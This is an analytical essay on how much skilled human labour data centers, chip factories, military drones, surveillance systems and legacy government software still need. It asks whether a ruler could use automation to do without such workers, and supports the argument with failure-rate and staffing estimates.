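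The extreme version is to seal the computers up and never open them. In Project Natick, Microsoft filled a steel container holding 864 servers with dry nitrogen, sank it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland in 2018, and raised it two years later. Only 6 of the 855 servers Microsoft tracked had failed, compared with 8 of 135 similar servers on land. Microsoft thought the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things both helped. If so, maintenance workers cause some of the failures in ordinary data centers. But these servers ran much cooler than today's AI servers, and Microsoft has since said it isn't building data centers under the sea.

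Companies now want to put computers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful but technicians can't visit. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out that space robots have replaced batteries and cameras on the International Space Station under the control of people on the ground, but have never done hundreds of repairs a year. They have also never repaired a broken repair robot. Orbital data centers would probably have to be disposable for now. A ruler who owned some would be safe from a technicians' strike, but would need rockets to launch replacements.

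Sealing a data center costs far more than paying technicians to repair it. Suppose a data center needs 12,500 servers at $400,000 each, or $5 billion in total. If 2% fail each month and nobody repairs them, the owner must start with 27% more servers to still have 12,500 working after a year, which adds about $1.4 billion. Employing seventy technicians at $100,000 each for that year would cost $7 million. No company would choose sealing at that price, though a ruler might for a small data center that controls the security forces.

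### If nobody replaced anything

If a share $m$ of the working servers fails permanently each month, the share still working after $t$ months is $(1-m)^t$. The rate $m$ is very uncertain. IBM's 2% to 5% is probably too high, because it presumably includes some failures that a reset could fix, while the rates from Project Natick are probably too low for AI servers.

| Monthly loss | Source of the rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years |
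|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Natick, under the sea | 99.7% | 99% |
| 0.24% | Natick's comparison servers on land | 97% | 92% |
| 2% | IBM, low end | 78% | 48% |
| 5% | IBM, high end | 54% | 16% |

Even at IBM's rates, half the servers would still work after 13 to 34 months. An automated grid might work tolerably for only two to four months without repairs, so a shortage of electricity would probably stop the computers before their own failures did.

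The table also leaves out failures of power and cooling inside the building, which take out many servers at once. Suppose each hall has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and a pump lasts three years on average. Without repairs, about 92% of the halls would still have cooling after one year, but only 60% after three. Combined with a 2% monthly loss of servers, that would leave 72% of the original capacity after one year and 29% after three. With a few mechanics who did nothing but replace pumps, 48% would remain after three years.

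## Chip factories and the supply of parts

Spare pumps can keep a data center cool, but its servers eventually need new processors. These come from chip factories, or fabs. A fab processes wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 30 centimeters across. Machines coat a wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material, and repeat this for the next layer. Engineers call the printing step lithography, and the Dutch company ASML makes most of the machines for it. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes a process of hundreds of steps that can take up to six months in total.

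### What people still do in a fab

Lee guessed correctly that machines already do most of the routine work in a leading fab, where people hardly touch the wafers. Carriers on ceiling rails move the wafers between machines in sealed boxes that hold up to 25 each. Scheduling software decides where each box goes next, and the machines load the wafers themselves. Other machines measure how well each new layer lines up with the one below, and software uses the results to correct the lithography machine's settings.

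Chip factories, or fabs, still employ a lot of people. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* reports more than 3,000 workers at the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Only one fab was running there, though some of the workers were probably preparing the next ones. By comparison, a data center with 100,000 GPUs might need only 100 to 145 people.

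Much of the work is preventive maintenance. The plasma in an etching machine leaves deposits on the walls of its chamber and wears away the parts inside, so technicians regularly open the chamber, clean it and replace parts. A new part doesn't behave exactly like the old one, so they then run test wafers and adjust the machine until its results match those from before. This can take longer than changing the part.

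The hardest job is finding out why yield has dropped. Yield is the share of chips that work. In a simple model where defects land at random,

$$\text{yield} = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area of a chip and $D$ the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90% of phone chips of 1 square centimeter work, but only 45% of large AI processors of 8 square centimeters. If a fab loses some of its best engineers and defects double, the phone chips drop to 82% and the AI processors to 20%. The real loss would be smaller because chipmakers can switch off a damaged section of a processor and sell the rest. But a ruler who wants AI chips still needs better engineers than one who wants chips for radios.

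Engineers may also learn of a fault very late. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of the line. If a faulty etching machine processes 3,000 wafers a month, waiting for the electrical tests could expose up to 4,500 more wafers to the fault. AI should be good at searching the records for what the bad wafers have in common, though its explanation would still need testing on real wafers.

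### ASML's engineers

A fab's own staff can't do all the maintenance its machines need. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. About 10,000 of its more than 44,000 employees work in customer support, keeping machines running around the clock. Evertiq (2026) reports that ASML planned to cut about 1,700 jobs but expected customer support to keep growing.

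ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance*, an older page, lists more than 6,000 support engineers and 4,000 machines, or about 1.5 engineers per machine. According to the same page, a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of dollars a minute. At $2,000 a minute, a ten-hour stop costs $1.2 million, so it makes sense to keep engineers nearby even if they are often waiting.

According to ASML's job advertisement *Technical Support Generalist*, these teams install, repair and maintain the machines, check that they meet specification, and pass on know-how to the customer. In *Field Service Engineer*, an advertisement for a job in Arizona, ASML accepts applicants with a technical education and less than a year of experience. Across the company, 52% of employees have been there less than five years. Newcomers can evidently become useful fairly quickly when they have experienced colleagues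 to call.

Those colleagues can do part of their work remotely, such as reading a machine's logs, suggesting tests and sending software corrections. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says that support engineers also use AI to diagnose machines, which can make preventive maintenance more efficient. Someone still has to be at the machine to replace a worn part and align the new one.

ASML has also lost knowledge of its own machines. It introduced the PAS 5500 line in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those machines are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, the company has had to recover lost documentation, reverse engineer its own designs and replace obsolete electronics, partly because engineers who knew the machines have retired. This work has gone on for about ten years and has been expensive, but it has kept the machines working.

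### What a ban on service would do

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, may soon test what happens without this help. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs. If they refused, the United States could impose the ban itself. The ban would cover repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government has formally rejected the bill. It was still a draft at the end of November.

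ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think the affected machines would all be inoperable within a year. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at the fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. But ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would halt, because most of these engineers are Chinese. They would stay in China when their employers left, and the fabs could hire them at higher salaries. Engineers come from abroad only for some specialized jobs.

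American toolmakers such as Lam Research and Applied Materials have been unable to service machines in China's advanced fabs since late 2022, but those fabs still produce advanced chips, so a year without official service doesn't always stop a fab. The MATCH Act would be a stronger test, because Japanese and Chinese companies make alternatives to many American machines, while nobody in China can yet replace ASML's best ones.

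ChinaTalk expects the supply of parts to be a bigger problem than the supply of skilled people. An engineer can change employers in a week, but can't make a laser or a lens alone.

Foreign contractors are a smaller risk to a ruler if they hire local people, because most of the skill stays in the country when the company leaves.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, which announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, planned full production at its first Arizona chip factory in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because too few workers in Arizona knew how to install equipment in a chip factory. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) reports that TSMC was sending hundreds of people from Taiwan to help. It had also sent several hundred American recruits to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more.

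Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, was not surprised by the delay to TSMC's US fab. EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient* quotes him as saying that people in only a few places, mostly Taiwan and South Korea, had refined the skill of building fabs over decades.

TSMC's Arizona fab performed well once its equipment was installed. In October 2024, TSMC's US president said the fab's yield was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). By July 2026, the fab was contributing to profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second fab was delayed from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 (Fortune, 2024), and the current target is the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*).

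Arizona is strong evidence that this skill can leave Taiwan. TSMC blamed the shortage for a delay of about a year, not decades. But TSMC had nearly every advantage. It was transferring a process that it already ran in Taiwan, it could send as many experts as it needed, and its suppliers cooperated. The newcomers also had help achieving those yields. According to Silicon Wire, just over half of the workers were American hires, and most of the others were Taiwanese employees on temporary assignments to train them. Lee's estimate of decades was for a world in which all the experts had vanished, which has never been tested.

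TSMC's Arizona factory isn't self-sufficient either. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that processors made there still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory chips. TSMC has also shipped sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona, because that was cheaper than buying it in the United States.

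### Copying a factory without understanding it

Intel developed another way to move skill between fabs because, in the 1980s, its new fabs often took a long time to match the yields of the fab that had developed the process. Under this method, which Intel named Copy Exactly, a new fab uses the same machines, settings and chemicals as the old one, and engineers copy details as small as the lengths of pipes. They then compare measurements at each stage, and if the results differ, they look for something they failed to copy.

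Builders of the TEA laser failed because they could not tell which features mattered. Intel's engineers avoid this problem by copying everything. An AI system could probably copy even more faithfully than people, since it can check thousands of settings every day and flag every difference, including small ones that people might dismiss as harmless.

But Copy Exactly requires a working fab to copy and suppliers who keep selling the same products. If sanctions cut off one brand of pump oil, engineers would have to work out whether another oil would affect the wafers, a kind of question the method lets them avoid. A ruler who copied a foreign fab perfectly could therefore run it well until one of those products had to be replaced with a different one.

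### Samsung's plan for fabs without people

Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics to push shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030* describes the South Korean chipmaker's plan to go further and convert all its factories, at home and abroad. Software agents would manage quality, production and logistics, and simulations would cover every process from the arrival of materials to shipping.

Samsung's motive appears to be partly political. Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* presents the plan as a way to escape the bargaining power of chip workers who had just won a dispute over bonuses. A ruler who fears skilled workers would have the same reason to automate, so Samsung's progress is worth following.

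So far there is little visible progress toward chip factories that run without workers. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* reports that one of the central systems, then early in development, could automatically manage only how evenly plasma spreads inside a machine. In 2025 Samsung and Nvidia announced a computing system for chipmaking with more than 50,000 GPUs, which Nvidia expects to help with predictive maintenance and process improvements. SEMI, the industry's trade association, has been preparing a roadmap of five technology stages leading to an autonomous fab.

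Most of these plans involve software that makes decisions. Asia Times cites Korean reports that finding the causes of defects is a top priority, and AI may well take over much of that work by 2030. None of the plans describes a robot that can clean an etching chamber or replace a lithography machine's laser. Digital Today defines an autonomous factory as one that applies AI to all its processes, which is much easier to achieve than a factory with no people in it.

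Even if Samsung dismissed all its technicians, ASML's engineers would still come to its chip factories. They work for another company and don't belong to Samsung's union. Samsung would have replaced one group of skilled workers with another, and a ruler who did the same might find the second group harder to threaten.

TSMC plans to staff its factories with people. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) reports a projection that the expanded Arizona campus will support more than 21,000 jobs after construction.

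### The people behind one laser

Fabs print most chip layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, because those layers don't need EUV. Many DUV machines get their light from an excimer laser, which sends electric pulses through a gas, usually neon with a little fluorine and either argon or krypton. Each pulse wears down the electrodes slightly. A laser chamber that lasts 50 billion pulses needs replacing after about six months if the laser fires 6,000 times a second for half of each day.

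ChinaTalk says that ASML's engineers replace worn-out lasers, which usually come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. Many other people have worked on the laser before it reaches the fab:

| Stage | Typical countries | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining fluorspar, the source of the fluorine | China, Mexico | Blast rock, repair crushers and trucks |
| Separating neon from air and purifying it | China, South Korea, Ukraine | Maintain compressors, test purity |
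| Growing crystals for the laser's windows | Germany, Japan, United States | Inspect and polish the crystals |
| Building and testing the laser | United States, Japan | Assemble, align, find faults |
| Shipping and storage | Every country on the route | Secure cargo, repair cranes, drive the last miles |
| Installing it in the fab | The fab's own country | Swap the laser, restore the machine to specification |

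This supply chain spans at least seven countries before the laser reaches its customer, not counting the electronics. No stage needs many people per laser, but making one laser a month takes nearly the same range of specialists as making a hundred. A small isolated state would therefore need nearly all of those specialists even if it needed only a few lasers.

A ruler could replace some of these workers more easily than others. A new truck driver needs weeks of training, and driverless trucks already carry some freight between depots. Automated ports move containers without drivers, though people still fasten the containers to the ships. People who can tell a good crystal from a slightly flawed one are much scarcer.

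The chip supply chain can survive the loss of a supplier if there are others. Before 2022, Ukraine purified roughly half of the neon that the world's chipmakers used. Russia's invasion stopped the two main plants and prices soared, but chip factories kept running on stored gas, recycling and new supplies from Asia. An isolated state would have had only stored gas and recycling.

### How much one state could make for itself

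ASML buys about 80% of its machines' parts, by value, from some 900 suppliers. If a state needed just 50 people to copy each supplier's work, it would need 45,000 in total, about as many as ASML employs, and they would have to learn 900 different specialties.

China has tried harder than anyone to replace foreign chipmaking equipment, yet its imports of such equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Tech and Business' *Senate Bill Would Ban US Exports of DUV Chipmaking Equipment to China*. The rise doesn't prove that the effort failed, because China was also building many new fabs and had reason to stockpile machines before further bans. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines close to good enough for advanced chips, but lithography is far behind. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*,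 reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own machines. ASML would lose sales under the act, but the argument is plausible.

If China, with its huge market and many engineers, still needs ASML, a smaller state has little hope of making advanced chips alone soon. It could make simpler chips instead. ASML says machines like the PAS 5500 make around two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones. Chips from 1990s equipment are good enough for many motors, sensors and power supplies, though not for training large AI models.

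### Living on stockpiles

A fab is hard to run from a stockpile. Some of the light-sensitive chemicals it uses expire within about a year, and nobody can predict which parts will fail. If a state expects to need $\lambda$ parts of one kind and stores $s$ of them, the chance of running out is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{s}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Suppose a fab has 1,000 kinds of part that rarely fail, and needs an average of 0.1 of each over three years, or 100 parts in all. If it stores one of each, it will run short of about five kinds. If it stores two of each, it has about an 86% chance of not running short of any, but it must buy 2,000 parts and will use only about 100 of them.

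Repair makes a stockpile last much longer. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories. If a state could do the same, 100 spares of a common part would cover about 1,000 replacements. But repair takes technicians and test equipment, so a ruler who wants to do without technicians has to store about ten times as many spares.

Finished chips are better to store, because they keep for years in dry packaging. At a 2% monthly loss, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would need 15,000 spare servers to stay at full strength for five years without new production, at a cost of $6 billion. If technicians could repair 90% of the failed servers, 1,500 spares would be enough, at $600 million. Either way, the state could keep running its AI systems for years after losing access to every fab in the world. But its hardware would be five years old by the end, while rivals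 who could still buy from TSMC would have replaced theirs.

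## Armed drones, surveillance and other automated security systems

A ruler whose computers are five years behind everyone else's may still hold on to power by force. Machines could reduce the number of people the ruler needs to do this, or only change which people are needed.

### The people behind one drone patrol

The US Air Force measures its use of large drones in patrols. One patrol keeps a drone over a region almost around the clock, as GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) explains. This takes several aircraft, because some are on their way out or back, or in the repair shop. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 212 people behind one patrol with four aircraft:

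| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Analyzing video and intercepted signals | 42 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Flying the aircraft and running its sensors | 28 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Coordinating missions | 10 |

Other counts are a little lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for a patrol of Predators or Reapers, the main armed drones of the time. It gives 260 for the larger, unarmed Global Hawk, including 160 who analyze images. Some of the difference probably comes from how much support each count includes. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) separates a combat unit's "direct" personnel from a larger total that includes the units supporting it.

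In 2015 the Air Force was flying 60 drone patrols, which needed roughly 10,000 to 13,000 people at 170 to 212 per patrol. Air Force Reserve Command says these people came from more than 30 career fields, including weather forecasting. A McClatchy news story, quoted in the forum thread *Contractors, UAVs, and the future of war* (UASIT, 2012), compares the 168 people behind a Predator with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter. The Predator figure covers 24 hours in the air, while an F-16 mission usually lasts only a few hours, so the comparison doesn't show that drones need more people for the same amount of flying.

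AI could remove many of these jobs, since software can already fly aircraft and search video. If it took over flying, sensors, analysis and coordination, 80 of the 212 jobs would disappear. If the leadership and weapons tactics jobs were also eliminated, only the 77 maintainers would remain, or 36% of the original staff. Most maintainers probably work at the airfield, whereas the crews who fly the missions can work from another continent.

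Replacing drone pilots and video analysts could have a larger political effect than the number of jobs removed would imply. They see whom a drone is about to attack, so they are best placed to refuse. A mechanic may never learn what an aircraft did after it was repaired. A ruler who kept only the mechanics would still depend on skilled workers, but would have removed the ones most likely to object to a particular order.

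Automating the crews' work would also end a shortage of pilots and sensor operators. Training a Reaper crew takes about a year. GAO found that in September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 funded positions and 919 sensor operators for 1,277. It was also short of instructors and temporarily shortened the training to cope.

### Repairing drones or replacing them

Mechanics can't repair a drone that an enemy has shot down, so a drone fleet also depends on the factory that builds replacements. Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026) reports that the United States lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers in its air campaign against Iran. About 135 were left, 54 fewer than the Air Force's long-standing minimum. The manufacturer had closed the production line in 2025 and had fewer than ten to sell. A fully equipped Reaper can cost up to $50 million.

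The Air Force wants the Reaper's successor to be suitable for mass production and cheap enough to lose. Ukraine already uses much smaller drones this way. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine made around two million in 2024. Many were small attack drones that cost a few hundred dollars and don't need to be maintained for long, because they destroy themselves when they hit something.

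Assembling a drone doesn't take rare skills either. Ukrainian volunteers have learned to build drones at home from kits of parts. If assembly takes three hours, about 3,300 full-time workers could build two million drones a year, and a ruler could train replacements quickly. But many of the motors, batteries and electronics came from China. Ukraine had come to rely less on mechanics and more on foreign factories, as a state does when it stockpiles computer chips.

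### Workshops and ground robots in Ukraine

Cheap drones need redesigning more often than they need repair. When Russian jammers block one radio frequency, Ukrainian technicians switch to another. As jamming became more widespread, both armies began to use drones controlled through a trailing optical fiber instead of by radio. The Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. At a failure rate of 70%, each hit takes more than three drones on average, so a technician who finds a better antenna can add as many hits as thousands of extra drones would.

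Much of this happens in workshops close to the front, where technicians change radios, load new software, attach explosives, and repair the larger bomber drones that are meant to come back. They also maintain ground robots, which mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with ground robots and aerial drones but no infantry. The attack still needed skilled people to prepare the machines, steer them from a distance, and repair them afterward.

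Ukraine planned to supply its forces with 15,000 ground robots in 2025. When these robots get stuck in mud or lose their radio links, a crew has to recover them under fire or abandon them. A police robot on a paved street operates in easier conditions.

The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has likewise said that no single type of drone wins wars and that armies need a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). But Ukraine is fighting an army with its own engineers. Unarmed protesters can't usually jam a drone, so a ruler who wanted only to control protesters could keep using the same design for much longer. If the protesters later got jammers from a foreign government, the ruler would also need engineers to redesign the drones.

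### Cameras and robot dogs

Surveillance cameras need far less work than aircraft. Suppose a city has 100,000 cameras and each breaks down once in five years on average, or about 55 breakdowns a day across the city. If a crew of two can fix four a day, the city needs 14 crews on duty, or about 40 employees after allowing for weekends. About 98% of the cameras work at any time if each broken one waits a month for repair, and 83% if it waits a year. Even if every technician quit, about 82% of the cameras would still work after one year and 55% after three.

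Some real camera systems have done worse. After a fatal shooting on a train in 2016, the San Francisco area's BART rail system admitted that roughly three quarters of the cameras on its trains were decoys or didn't work. In July 2019, a disk failure stopped about half the cameras at a federal jail in Manhattan from recording. Staff had not fixed it when the financier Jeffrey Epstein died there nearly two weeks later.

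Neither case shows that camera repair takes rare skill. BART had chosen to install decoys, and replacing a disk is easy. The owners hadn't made the repairs a priority, and a ruler who cared more could use software to flag every dead camera within minutes. The jail case shows that one shared part can disable many cameras at once, so a few people who understand the servers and networks matter more than the crews who service the cameras.

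Hostile residents can add to the repair work by damaging equipment. In 2023, opponents of a charge on polluting vehicles in London damaged or stole hundreds of the cameras that enforced it. The charge survived because contractors kept replacing the cameras. In an uprising, repair crews might need guards, so the state would have to send people back to the streets that the cameras were supposed to watch.

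Robot dogs can reduce the number of guards a site needs. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the Spot robots that patrol data centers cost $175,000 to $300,000 each, and that their maker, Boston Dynamics, expects them to pay for themselves within two years. This is plausible if a robot replaces one round-the-clock guard post, which takes five guards and would cost $250,000 a year at $50,000 each. Frequent breakdowns would lengthen the payback period. Spot can also look for leaks. If it finds an intruder, it alerts the authorities, so someone still has to come.

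### Lindsay's argument about institutions

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, doubts that armies can replace people with AI on a large scale. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that AI makes prediction easier, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, and that this increases the value of data to learn from and of judgment about what to predict and how to use the answer. Companies get both from stable institutions, such as shared technical standards and agreed goals. War tends to destroy these conditions, because enemies deceive each other and people on the same side disagree about aims.

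Lindsay also points out that military systems break down constantly and people have to repair and adapt them. The computer scientist David Parnas made a related point in 1985, when he opposed Ronald Reagan's plan for automated missile defense. Parnas wrote that military software became reliable because people corrected it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such corrections.

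Lindsay expects automation to work best on tasks that an organization has already made routine, as in logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. Lindsay also thinks fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible.

Part of this argument is out of date. Lindsay described the AI of the time as narrow prediction and wrote that ride-hailing services still needed human drivers in crowded streets. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in such streets, and AI agents write and correct software that once needed a programmer present. But the taxis also support the argument, since they work in mapped cities with depots, traffic laws and remote assistants. Better AI lets organizations automate more tasks, but it has not made the organizations unnecessary.

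The Pentagon's plans fit this view. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo under which the command will begin operating on October 1, 2027 and help "build and sustain" unmanned systems. The memo also set a December 4, 2026 deadline for directing the services on careers in robotics. Each service will have its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that the Army has created one.

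The Army has also created a job for robotics specialists. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) describes ten warrant officers who finished a 19-week course in coding, AI and robotics in October 2026. The Army had found that units didn't know how to fit robots into operations, so these officers will advise commanders on using them. In *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026), the head of Special Forces training says that autonomy on the battlefield requires more than drone pilots and mechanics.

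Nineteen weeks is much less than the year a Reaper crew needs, but the Army chose people who already knew a lot, including one graduate with nearly two decades of drone experience. Bureaucracies also tend to create commands and job titles, so the new posts are only modest evidence that the machines can't work without the people who fill them.

Lindsay's argument is about war. A ruler who wants to control a country at peace has an easier task, because the state already has maps, identity records and phone data, most people follow a routine, and the ruler can settle disagreements about aims by decree. If automation depends on institutions, repression should be easier to automate than war, at least until the opposition becomes organized enough to fight back.

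### Hiring foreigners to keep weapons working

Some states buy maintenance and training along with their weapons. Saudi Arabia's air force flies British and American jets, and the British company BAE Systems employs several thousand people in the country to help maintain its aircraft and train its crews. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, said in 2016 that the Saudi air force couldn't operate without American and British support. In a 2019 television documentary, a former BAE employee estimated that all Saudi jets would be grounded within 7 to 14 days if the company's staff left.

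Nobody has tested that estimate. In June 2019, a British court ruled that the government had wrongly approved arms exports for the war in Yemen, and the government stopped issuing new licenses for about a year. Existing licenses stayed valid, support continued, and Saudi jets kept flying. Britain could have grounded many of them but chose not to, and doing so would have risked losing a very large customer.

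A ruler who hires foreign mechanics therefore avoids the risk of a strike at home but takes on the risk that a foreign government will withdraw them. This may work well while that government wants the contracts, but the support can end suddenly, as it did for the Afghan air force in 2021. Most of BAE's staff in Saudi Arabia are now Saudis. Like ASML's Chinese engineers, they would probably stay if the company left, but relying on them brings back some of the dependence on local workers, and parts and software would still come from abroad.

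Large states make this exchange too. According to the McClatchy story, American drone operations would have stopped without civilian contractors, although those contractors were at least subject to American law.

### A week and ten years

Putting down a protest for a week takes much less upkeep than holding a country for years. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 police robots that each work eight hours a day and break down once in 100 hours on average. If nobody repairs them, the share still working after $t$ days is

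$$e^{-8t/100}$$

About 570 still work after a week, which may be enough to clear a few squares, but only about 90 work after a month. Even by the BAE employee's estimate, a Saudi ruler would have had jets for the first week.

If the ruler uses all 1,000 robots every day for years, 80 will break down each day. If each repair takes five hours and a mechanic spends six hours a day on repairs, the ruler needs about 67 mechanics on duty and 95 on the payroll. At $50,000 a year per mechanic and $200 in parts per repair, this would cost about $11 million a year. Replacing every broken robot at $2,000 each would cost about $58 million a year. A ruler who distrusted mechanics might pay that, but would then rely on a factory to deliver 80 robots a day. Nobody could afford to replace machines as expensive as Reapers at this rate.

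Few rulers would need all their robots every day. If people had seen what the robots could do and mostly stayed at home, the ruler might send the robots out one day in ten, and about ten mechanics could keep up with the repairs. But an uprising that required every robot daily would multiply the repairs by ten. The ruler would need some 85 more mechanics within weeks, and would have to recruit them from a population in which many people had just joined the uprising.

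## Old government software and the programmers who maintain it

A ruler who recruits 85 more mechanics has to pay them, and the payroll and tax programs involved may be decades old. Governments still depend on many legacy systems, meaning old software or hardware that few people know how to change safely. Software doesn't wear out, so a program can keep running for years after everyone who understood it has left. Problems start when somebody needs to change it.

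### Why states keep old programs

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in a system from the 1960s called the Individual Master File. Programmers wrote it in COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, and in assembly language, which spells out each instruction to the processor. Programs like this are usually reliable because people have corrected them for decades, and a failed replacement could stop refunds or pensions for millions. But the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that old systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones.

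Many of the rules exist only in the code. Legislatures keep changing taxes and benefits, programmers add exceptions, and often nobody records why. Suppose a pension program pays one group of widows a day early. The cause could be a forty-year-old mistake or a court ruling, and a programmer who has only the code can't tell which. The code also determines how amounts are rounded. COBOL programs drop fractions of a cent unless the programmer specifies rounding, so a new version that rounded to the nearest cent would change about half of the amounts that include a fraction.

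Other systems rely on the old data formats. A program may expect a date of birth in characters 41 to 48 of every record. If somebody inserts one character earlier in the record, every program that reads the file will read the wrong characters as the date, including forgotten programs at other agencies.

Changes to old government software can take a long time. Hill (2025) writes in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* that the IRS did not start processing some businesses' pandemic tax credits until 12 months after Congress passed the relief laws, and some tax deferrals until 16 months after, because it lacked updated programming and guidance.

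GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scored 69 old systems that 24 US agencies named as most in need of modernizing. The 11 most critical were 23 to 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three of them. In the UK, an estimated 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier.

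Counts of legacy systems depend on how each agency defines "legacy." The IRS has more than 700 business systems and used to classify half of them as legacy. In April 2025 it dropped age and programming language from its definition, so its count could now fall even if it replaces no systems.

### The part of a program that isn't in the code

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory of the program. Programmers who have it can explain what each piece of code corresponds to in the world, why it was written that way, and how best to change it when the world changes. Naur thought they could never write all of this understanding down.

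One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it, and received the full code, extensive design notes and advice from the original group. They proposed additions that ignored features already built into the compiler, even though the notes discussed those features. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers worked on the compiler without the original group's advice, and after about ten years its original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

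Naur said that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. A dead program can still produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the team's understanding, which he called the program's theory, from documentation alone, and usually preferred to let a new team write a new program.

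This argument rests on a few cases, but it suggests how a ruler could manage without programmers for a while. The IRS has to update its software before every filing season to account for inflation and new laws. A ruler could avoid these updates by leaving the tax rules unchanged. Inflation would then push people into higher tax brackets, which the ruler might not mind. But a war or an epidemic could require new taxes and payments within weeks, when a year's delay would do the most harm.

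### Who still knows the old code

In April 2020, as unemployment claims soared, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. Other states with old unemployment systems were also looking for COBOL programmers. The historian Mar Hicks later argued that New Jersey's COBOL programs had held up and that the newer website where people filed claims had caused the breakdowns. The appeals are therefore better evidence of a shortage of programmers than of a failure in the old code.

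The IRS now has a similar shortage. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the agency's old programming languages, and that the employees who know them are eligible to retire. British agencies have trouble hiring technical staff of any kind. Half of their digital and data recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. The UK public sector spends 55% of its technology budget on contractors, consultants and outside service providers, and the UK review found that relying on temporary staff makes it harder to retain knowledge of the systems.

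A good programmer can learn COBOL fairly quickly, but learning why a particular tax program treats farmers differently from fishermen takes much longer. A retired COBOL programmer from a bank would have to learn that too.

### Replacing the US tax agency's master file

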